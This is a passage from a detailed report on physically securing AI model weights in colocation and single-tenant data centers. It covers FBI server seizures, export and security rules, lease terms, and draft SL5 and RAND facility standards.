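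An AI tenant with another site that can take over the work could respond faster than the department did. It can erase the weights and withdraw the keys within a day, and move the hardware later. The department also started with its most sensitive data, but didn't finish removing it until more than three years after the sale.

### When the police take the servers

Core IP Networks rented out data center space on two floors of 2323 Bryan Street in Dallas. At 6 a.m. on April 2, 2009, FBI agents arrived with a search warrant. They appear to have taken every server there, including equipment belonging to about 50 businesses, according to *FBI Seizes Servers at Dallas Data Center* (Miller, 2009). Core IP's chief executive, Matthew Simpson, said agents threatened to arrest customers who came to collect their machines.

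One of those customers, Liquid Motors, managed inventory for car dealers and was not a target of the investigation. *Company Caught in Texas Data Center Raid Loses Suit Against FBI* (Zetter, 2009) reports that Liquid Motors lost all its servers and backup tapes. The company had kept duplicate servers to prevent outages, but they were in the same building. It asked a federal court to order the return of its equipment. The court refused after hearing privately from the agent in charge, who said others might have used the equipment to commit fraud.

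Simpson said the FBI was after a former customer and that Core IP had done nothing illegal. But the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Texas, in *Defendant Sentenced To Serve 48 Months In Federal Prison*, says Simpson was convicted at trial in December 2011 and sentenced to 40 years. He and others had defrauded phone companies, power companies and the landlords of their own data centers. They hid behind shell companies and paid people, some of them homeless, to pose as the officers, so a tenant that checked only the registered owners would have learned nothing useful.

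Three weeks earlier, the FBI had raided another Dallas data center company, Crydon, whose owner said it housed equipment for more than 300 customers. Data Center Knowledge wrote that it was unclear why agents took everything from data centers with so many uninvolved customers. The agent's statement about Liquid Motors partly explains this, because the FBI suspected that the fraud might have passed through equipment whose owners knew nothing about it.

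When the FBI raided DigitalOne in 2011, it was interested in one of the company's clients, but DigitalOne's chief executive said agents also took tens of unrelated servers and knocked at least 120 companies offline. Among them was the news network Curbed, whose owner said it had shared a rack with the target, according to iTnews' *FBI rack raid knocks 'tens' offline*. The bookmarking service Pinboard lost access to its main database server and had to run on a backup.

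Marco Arment, who ran the reading service Instapaper, first believed the FBI had nearly all of its data. According to a correction in Daring Fireball's *The FBI Confiscated an Instapaper Server in an Unrelated Raid* (2011), DigitalOne later told him that agents had taken a single chassis of 16 servers and left behind the separate unit that held his drives. DigitalOne is the only source for this account and for the figure of 120 companies.

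DigitalOne's customers shared racks, which made it easy to take the wrong company's equipment. A locked cage or suite makes that mistake less likely, but it may not help when the landlord is the suspect, as at Core IP. Encrypted drives protect the data in either case if the keys are stored elsewhere. The tenant also needs a copy of its weights and checkpoints at another site, under a different landlord.

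Coded labels, which hide a tenant's name from its neighbors, could make it harder for officers to see which racks they should leave alone. The operator should therefore keep a current record of which tenant each code refers to, ready to show to anyone with a warrant.

### What the rules require

The most detailed American rule on storing model weights never became lasting policy. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), often called the AI Diffusion Rule, set conditions for exporting advanced AI chips and weights in January 2025. It is now defunct, but its security guidelines are still a useful model. Three of its paragraphs covered the places where companies could store the weights of the most advanced models abroad:

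| Paragraph | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| 14: buildings and chips | A yearly check by an accredited outside assessor; protection against tampering and seizure of chips; no windows in server areas; a constant guard patrol, or intrusion detection with a 15-minute response |
| 15: weights | Storage on devices that no other organization uses or keeps data on; limits on how fast data can leave |
| 18: people | A vetting plan for everyone with access; stricter checks for unescorted access; a program to detect insider threats |

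Paragraph 15 required separate devices, but not a separate room, cage or building. A company could have met that requirement with its own server in a shared row, next to any neighbor. Paragraph 14 cited parts of a Defense Department construction standard, which may have added requirements for the rooms.

The vetting rules might have done more to keep neighbors apart. They barred anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China and certain other countries from entering the data center unescorted. In a shared building, this could have applied to other tenants' technicians, but it is unclear from the rules whether "data center" meant the whole building or only the part a company rented.

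Under the speed limits, any connection fast enough to leak the weights in six months or less could give access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. For a one-terabyte model, that threshold is about half a megabit per second, far slower than an ordinary home connection.

Under the rule, the government would also have known who the neighbors were. Some data center companies had to list their current and potential customers when they applied for approval to import chips, then report their current customers every six months. Other tenants would not have seen those lists.

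Shah and Feldman describe two other efforts that failed. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making cloud providers verify who used their servers to train AI models. It later drafted limits on selling Chinese equipment to American data centers, but the Trump administration shelved them in early 2026. Shah and Feldman argue that the government could still use its existing powers to block foreign owners, but those powers mostly don't apply abroad.

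NIST's July 2026 draft, SP 800-239, comes closest to describing the problem. Guo and Tomlinson list data leaks between tenants, side channels, competition for shared resources and physical tampering as risks of shared infrastructure. They also describe a "trust dilemma" in which users, model owners and operators each need protection from the others. But the draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, building, power and cooling controls, supply chain and staff to a separate initiative, so it offers little help with choosing a landlord.

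The draft is voluntary, and the comment period closed on September 25, 2026. The law firm Wiley Rein says in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that government purchasing rules and commercial contracts may incorporate the final version, as they have with earlier NIST publications.

Another proposal would bar phone and internet carriers from connecting to companies on the Covered List, which names suppliers that the American telecommunications regulator, the FCC, considers a national security risk. The FCC (2026) voted on April 30 to seek comment on the proposal and does not appear to have issued a final rule. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes Limits on Section 214 Authority* (2026), the ban could extend to data centers that those companies run. A tenant in such a building might then lose its carriers, even if it had nothing to do with the landlord's listing.

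No American rule now in force appears to require operators to tell tenants who their neighbors are, so most tenants need to put that requirement in the contract.

### Terms to put in the contract

The table sets out what a tenant with secret weights should ask for. The numbers are suggestions, not industry standards.

| Term | What to ask for | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership changes | Notice when anyone buys 10 percent or more of the operator or its parent, and a right to leave without a fee | A listed company may be unable to warn one customer before the public |
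| Adjacent tenants | Notice of new neighbors from listed countries, and first refusal on the space next door | Reserving empty space costs money; shell companies can hide an owner |
| Staff screening | Background checks for everyone who may enter the enclosure, including contractors | Employment and privacy laws limit what an employer may ask |
| Inspection | A yearly visit to the shared areas and equipment the cluster depends on, and another after any incident | Other tenants' privacy |
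| Log access | Monthly entry records, and video on request | The operator may charge for it |
| Incident notice | A call within 24 hours of any break-in, tampering or unexplained outage | The operator may want to investigate first |
| Emergency entry | A definition of "emergency", immediate notice and the names of those who entered | The operator will keep the right to enter |
| Police requests | Immediate notice, and a promise to show officers which equipment is the tenant's | A court may order secrecy |
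| Liability | A higher cap for security failures | No operator is likely to insure the value of the weights |

The AI Diffusion Rule can help with the wording. It required companies to report stakes held by parties in China and certain other countries, except for very small holdings in some listed companies. It also listed ownership concerns, including financial health, the backgrounds of owners and senior managers, and any record of transferring technology without permission. A tenant can ask its landlord about all of these.

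The rule is a weaker model for incident notice because it allowed 30 days to report theft or tampering during shipping. If an operator keeps video for 90 days, a tenant told of a problem 30 days later would have only 60 days left to request the footage.

A right of first refusal on neighboring space can be easier to negotiate than a ban on particular neighbors. Morgan Lewis lists rights to adjacent capacity as a way for customers to plan for growth, so the operator will have seen the request before. The right also gives a tenant the chance to take the space before an unwelcome company does.

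**Liability caps** usually make compensation a poor substitute for security. Morgan Lewis notes that operators typically cap damages and exclude consequential (indirect) losses, which would probably include the lost value of stolen weights. The hardware alone may be worth more than the cap. At the North Dakota rate of about $156 per kilowatt a month, a 2 MW tenant would pay roughly $3.7 million a year. A cap of one year's fees would cover only a fraction of 128 modern GPU servers, which probably cost tens of millions of dollars.

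Service credits, the refunds an operator pays for missing its targets, do not help much either. They mainly cover power and cooling failures, and someone can copy the weights without causing one. The tenant should insure its hardware and use its bargaining power to get information and the right to end the contract.

If an operator goes **bankrupt**, its creditors may claim the tenants' machines in its building or delay their removal. Morgan Lewis recommends a waiver of liens (creditors' claims on property) and wording that says the operator is only holding the tenant's equipment. Some contracts also let the operator suspend service when a tenant's credit worsens, so an AI start-up should ask for a clear definition of what triggers a suspension, and for time to pay.

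The tenant should also find out who its landlord leases from and who owns the building. Core IP, for example, leased its space from Telx in a building that Digital Realty owned. In such cases, the tenant needs written confirmation from the companies above its landlord in the chain of leases that it may collect its equipment if the landlord fails.

The contract needs a separate clause on leaving that sets out the fees, the time allowed for removing equipment and the rent if the move runs late. The Defence Department's experience suggests that the tenant should secure an option to stay longer at a known price, even if it expects to leave quickly.

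A tenant with a few cabinets will probably have to accept the operator's standard contract, especially while space is scarce. It can still ask the questions about neighbors and walk away if the answers are poor. A tenant taking a hall has more bargaining power and should first negotiate terms on ownership changes, incident notice and log access. These terms put little burden on the operator and let the tenant know when it needs to act.

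### What the operator's audit certificate covers

Operators often answer security questions with an audit report or certificate. These documents can show that guards, doors and cameras worked as the operator described during a certain period, but not whether the tenant keeps its access list up to date, encrypts its drives or inspects its servers after a repair.

The tenant should first check that the report covers its own building and a recent period. Many such reports list the controls that the auditors assumed customers would run themselves. That list is a good starting point for the tenant's own audit, which should cover every task the operator has left to the tenant. An assessor who receives only the operator's certificate should ask for the tenant's audit too.

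## Taking a whole building

A tenant that takes a whole building has no neighbors, so no other tenant's technicians walk past its door. But it may still have a landlord, whose engineers and contractors know the building better than the tenant does. How much safer this makes an AI cluster depends largely on who runs the building.

### Five forms of single tenancy

*Evolution of Data Center Designs* (2025), a slide presentation, divides the market by who uses the space. Retail colocation providers split a building among many tenants, while wholesale providers lease large areas or entire data centers to a single tenant. An enterprise data center typically belongs to the one company that uses it. These labels don't show who controls access, so the table uses five narrower categories. It lists the usual arrangement for each, which a contract can change.

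| Form | Guards | Doors | Power and cooling | Building repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hall | Landlord | Landlord; sometimes the tenant at the hall door | Landlord | Landlord |
| Whole building on a shared campus | Landlord at the gate; either inside | Often the tenant inside | Landlord, perhaps with equipment that serves several buildings | Landlord |
| Leased building run by the landlord | Landlord, to the tenant's specification | Landlord's system, tenant's access list | Landlord | Landlord and its contractors |
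| Bare building fitted out by the tenant | Tenant | Tenant; the landlord may keep a right of entry | Tenant | Tenant inside; landlord for the roof and outer walls |
| Owned and operated site | Tenant | Tenant | Tenant, beyond the utility's connection | Tenant and its contractors |

In all five forms, the tenant normally owns the servers and decides who repairs them.

A tenant that leases a whole building may still have to share the common areas. Equinix's *Exhibit 10.103*, a lease the company filed in 2004, covers an entire building and part of a connecting structure, about 95,440 square feet in all, but gives the tenant only a non-exclusive right to use the common areas. Another lease, Equinix's *Exhibit 10.56*, counts parking areas and perimeter roads as common areas. Under terms like these, a tenant might need the landlord's permission to put up a fence or stop cars before they reach the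 wall.

When the landlord runs the building, it is responsible for the physical environment and core infrastructure, while the tenant is responsible for its servers and models, according to BCLP. The tenant is the only occupant but has little control over the building. Morgan Lewis' *Data Center Lease Considerations* advises restricting access by landlords and their agents, and notes that such restrictions affect the clauses on maintenance, construction, signs and confidentiality. The maintenance clause needs the most attention because maintenance gives the landlord's people a routine reason to enter.

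A tenant may also need permission to strengthen the building. QTS requires written descriptions, specifications and drawings before it approves any work on its sites. A tenant can more easily get agreement to thicker walls and extra doors before signing, while the landlord is still trying to win its business.

A bare building, often called a powered shell, usually has walls, a roof and an electricity supply. The tenant adds the cooling, electrical rooms, inner walls and doors, so it can choose the design and the contractors. It also has to watch a construction site, where many people come and go and later work may cover a hidden device or a gap in a wall. Guards and photographs of the work are therefore useful from the start of construction.

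### Which exposures a whole building removes

The table compares a landlord-run building with one that the tenant owns and runs. A bare building falls between them.

| Exposure | Run by a landlord | Owned and run by the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown neighbors in corridors and at the enclosure door | Removed | Removed |
| Other tenants' staff in docks, storerooms and unpacking rooms | Removed | Removed |
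| Neighbors who overload or monitor shared power and cooling | Removed, or reduced if another building uses the same equipment | Removed |
| A police raid aimed at someone else | Reduced; the landlord may be the target | Removed |
| Sale or bankruptcy of the landlord | Unchanged | Removed |
| Landlord's staff with keys and control of the door records | Unchanged | Removed |
| Contractors who maintain the building | Unchanged | Reduced, because the tenant can choose and vet them |
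| Carriers and cables outside the building | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Suppliers who could deliver an altered part | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| The tenant's own insiders | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Intruders who come in over the network | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Taking a whole building mainly removes the danger from neighboring tenants, but no public case appears to show one stealing a model. The known incidents more often involved people who would also work in a single-tenant building. A technician disconnected Cloudflare's cables, a contractor's mistake shut down cooling at Equinix in Singapore, and police arrested a security guard over the Icelandic thefts.

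Insiders may even have more freedom in a company's own building, where everyone they meet is a colleague. Walls between tenants would not have stopped a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents about chip design. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a group that writes security standards for AI data centers, cited the case in a May 2025 talk.

The power side channel can also remain after a tenant moves to a whole building. Almost all of the building's power use now comes from one cluster, with no other tenants' servers to obscure the pattern, so anyone who can see the utility's meter readings may be able to tell when a training run starts and stops.

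### What a whole building adds

A large lease can become public, making the building a conspicuous target. Applied Digital's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, names CoreWeave as the tenant of two buildings in Ellendale, North Dakota, and gives each building's capacity and the half-year when service should begin. Morgan Lewis notes that data center tenants often want to stay anonymous, which is difficult if the landlord is a listed company and the lease is worth billions of dollars.

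The law firm WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) lists three things that attract foreign adversaries to American data centers: concentrated sensitive data, advanced chips under export controls, and control systems that someone could manipulate. A building full of AI servers has all three. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) argues that data centers are becoming more valuable targets for physical attack as government agencies and infrastructure companies come to depend on AI. Anyone watching the gate of a single-tenant building also knows which company its visitors work with.

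**A guard force.** Staffing one guard post around the clock takes about five people, allowing for leave. Five posts, for example a gate, a dock, a control room and two patrols, would take about 25 people. At an assumed $40 an hour per guard, the five posts would cost about $1.75 million a year. At the Ellendale campus's average rate, that is less than 1 percent of the rent on a 100 MW building, but nearly half the rent on 2 MW. In a shared building, many tenants split this cost.

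The tenant also has to hire, train and supervise the guards, or check a contractor that does. A company that has never run a guard force may do this worse than a large colocation operator.

Applied Digital expects to receive about $3 billion over roughly 15 years for the 100 MW building and about $4 billion for a 150 MW one. The 100 MW building works out at about $16.7 million a month, more than 50 times the rent on 2 MW. A tenant with a 2 MW cluster would have to find a much smaller building or pay for a lot of empty space.

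Taking a whole building is a longer commitment than renting a cage. CoreWeave can extend each Ellendale lease three times, by five years each. It can also leave early for a fee, or without one if Applied Digital misses certain delivery deadlines. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that decisions about where to build can become costly or impossible to reverse. A tenant that comes to distrust its landlord can move nine racks out of a cage, but moving thousands of racks may take years.

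**Lead time** varies even more than cost. Morstyn, Zhou and Whitfield report in *Multiscale Grid Intelligence to Fight AI Data Centre Grid Defection* that a new data center in the US or Europe can now wait more than five years for a grid connection. CoreWeave's first building at Ellendale was complete about six months after CoreWeave signed the lease, but only because Applied Digital was already building it. A tenant in a hurry may therefore have to accept walls and electrical rooms that someone else designed.

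### Who holds control at recent AI sites

Applied Digital owns the Ellendale campus, where CoreWeave runs its computers. Applied Digital must meet agreed service levels, or it may have to pay CoreWeave credits. The filing shows who is responsible for the service, but not who employs the guards or controls the door system. To find that out, an assessor would need the lease's security terms.

The filing also shows how narrow a "change of control" can be. Applied Digital gave CoreWeave warrants, which are rights to buy Applied Digital shares at a fixed price. Under the warrant terms, a change of control includes someone acquiring at least 50 percent of the votes. The first sale at Global Switch would not have met that test. The leases may use different wording.

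Marble, the former cryptocurrency mine in North Carolina, has one tenant, but control may be split among three companies. If OpenAI is the user there, it has the most to lose from a security failure. Yet to find out who entered the server rooms, it may have to ask CoreWeave, which may have to ask Core Scientific for the door records.

Microsoft's Fairwater project in Wisconsin is closer to a data center that its user owns and operates. Data Center Frontier describes it as a single supercomputer with liquid cooling for the whole facility. A company that plans the building and the computer together can keep cooling equipment out of the server rooms and decide where every cable enters, but it still depends on builders, equipment makers and carriers.

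### Building to the standard of a government secure room

Ordinary data center walls are meant to stop burglars, but a state intelligence service has many more options. Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) sets the US government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence, called sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs).

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) adapt those rules for AI in their draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose contributors include security staff from AI companies and colocation providers. Security Level 5 (SL5) is the highest level on a scale that matches RAND's five categories of attacker. The draft compares the strongest category to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

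The draft, version 0.1 of March 2026, puts every machine with a network path to the protected models in a "Red Zone" built to ICD 705. The machines with direct access to the weights sit in "Weight Enclaves" inside that zone. The table compares the rules for these areas with those for ordinary colocation.

| Subject | SL5 draft | Ordinary colocation |
|---|---|---|
| Walls, floor and ceiling | A continuous barrier, including around pipes and ducts | Mesh cannot comply; a suite might, if its walls have no gaps above or below |
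| Entry | A mantrap at every way in and out | Usually a mantrap only at the building or floor entrance |
| People | Two authorized people present at all times; a constant escort for anyone without the highest clearance | Equinix's optional two-person rule checks only who opens the door |
| Shielding | Barriers to radio signals, filtered power, no wireless devices, and shielded racks for the weights | Perforated cabinet doors and shared wiring |
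| Cables | Hardened conduit and alarmed carriers for Weight Enclave traffic that leaves the zone | Often a plastic tube that a knife can cut |
| Alarms | Motion detection inside, and a response within 5 or 15 minutes | Depends on the operator |

ICD 705 requires responders to reach an alarm within 15 minutes if the room's classified material is locked in approved containers while the room is empty, and within 5 minutes if it is not. A running server is not locked in such a container, so the shorter limit would probably apply. Few remote sites could rely on the police to arrive that quickly, so the tenant would need its own response team there.

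Shielding protects against emanations, the faint radio and electrical signals that running equipment gives off. The government calls this field TEMPEST. The power filters would also weaken the voltage side channel. AI racks are awkward to shield because they have to release a lot of heat without leaving an opening for signals.

The rule on people would be expensive to follow in a large building. A 100 MW building would hold about 6,400 servers at SF Compute's ratio. If 2 to 5 percent of them failed each month, technicians would make four to eleven repairs a day. Someone would be in the server rooms almost constantly, and keeping two cleared people there at all hours would take about ten employees. Each visiting engineer from a manufacturer would also need a cleared escort.

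For SL5, the appendix leaves open **whether the machines with the weights need their own rack, room or building**, and how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones share. Areas with no network path to the protected models may be in the same building, so the draft does not rule out a purpose-built suite next to other tenants.

Other parts of the draft favor a large site. Each Weight Enclave has to be in a single facility, and only a limited amount of data can leave it over a cable. Anything beyond that limit has to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. A company that wants to train its largest models at SL5 may therefore need one facility big enough for the whole run.

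The tenant's own chief security officer or site security manager would certify the facility. This is quicker than waiting for a government inspector, but the company would be judging its own work, which the draft lists as another open question. If the landlord built the walls, someone independent of both companies should inspect them before the tenant certifies the facility.

The standard has changed little since March. The web edition from the SL5 Task Force (2026) was still version 0.1 when it was updated on June 4, and the construction rules in its *ICD 705 Facility Requirements* were the same. More detail may be coming. The agenda for a July workshop at NIST (2026) lists a talk on "AI705", an adaptation of ICD 705 for AI data centers, and another on a RAND standard for Security Level 3. A tenant designing a building now should ask the task force for its latest draft, because walls and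 shielding are hard to add once the servers are running.

### RAND's design and the remaining gaps

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a purpose-built SL5 facility for running finished models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. It also calls for formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that critical components behave as specified.

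These measures protect against people who never enter the building. For example, a diode that only lets data in cannot carry model weights out, even if an intruder has taken over the server behind it. The model's answers still have to leave by another route, which needs its own strict controls.

RAND acknowledges that the design's limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make it unsuitable for general use. It recommends such facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. According to RAND, one could be built today with proven technology, but it still needs detailed design and prototyping, so a tenant cannot order one yet. The design also does not solve the problem of protecting a training cluster, because the cluster's software changes often.

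Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used security standards with the needs of a data center that trains advanced models. It assumes one tenant and one owner, so none of the problems it finds come from neighbors or a landlord. The list is still long:

- Most traffic moves between machines inside the cluster, where ordinary network inspection cannot keep up.
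- An intruder who reaches the management controllers could spread across the whole cluster.
- A few companies supply most of the specialized hardware, so buyers have little power to demand changes.
- Existing standards do not adequately protect checkpoints.
- Stopping a training run to investigate wastes expensive computing time, which makes it harder to respond to an alarm.
- Common standards rarely ask for enough protection against emanations outside classified sites.

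A dedicated building helps with the last of these, if the tenant pays for shielding. The others are the same in a dedicated building as in a cage. The foundation recommends starting with NIST's general catalog of security controls and adding rules for AI clusters, as the SL5 draft does.

### Is a building with one tenant safer?

A 2 MW cluster might sit in a well-run suite whose walls reach from the concrete floor to the floor above. The tenant has its own locks on the cabinets, and cameras send their recordings to another site. The tenant keeps enough spare servers that one of its own engineers can handle repairs in a weekly visit. Other companies' technicians use the corridor but have no reason to enter the suite, and an attempt would probably set off an alarm.

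Suppose a tenant leases a 100 MW building where the landlord's contractors are still testing the cooling. Electricians, pipefitters and equipment makers' engineers work near the racks every day, and the landlord's badges open the doors. The building has no other tenants, but many more people than in the suite can stand beside a server without the tenant's employees watching, so the suite is safer against a bribed technician or a planted device.

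This comparison arguably sets a well-managed suite against a badly managed building. The building's tenant could have fewer strangers nearby than the suite's tenant if it escorted every contractor, ran its own doors and kept the cooling equipment in separate rooms. But the lease would have to allow those controls, and the tenant would have to apply them to about 50 times as many servers and repairs. A tenant without the staff to do that gains little security from having no neighbors.

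The comparison changes if the tenant has a cage and the attacker is a state intelligence service. An agency could rent the neighboring cage through a front company and wait for a chance to reach the racks, where confidential computing might not stop it. A dedicated building removes the neighboring space and lets the tenant add continuous walls, shielding and mantraps, which a mesh cage cannot have. The building is clearly the better choice if the tenant adds them.

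Even then, the agency could recruit an employee, alter a part before delivery or break in over the network. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's proposal for a national program, lists facility security as one of five areas of work, alongside hardware, software, personnel and support across all of them. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that AI data centers are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers.

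In her 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated informally that most leading AI companies were only finishing Level 2 or approaching Level 3, which covers crime syndicates and insiders. Some may have improved since. A company at that level would gain more at first from better network security and staff vetting than from thicker walls, because an agency that can copy the weights over the network doesn't need to enter the building.

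A company can improve its software in months, but a building may take years. The SL5 draft therefore focuses on work that has to start early, with the goal of letting a company switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. A tenant that expects to need that protection later can prepare by choosing a building with solid walls, space for mantraps at the server rooms, and cooling equipment that contractors can reach without passing the racks. It should also get the landlord's written permission to add shielding and take over the guards and doors.
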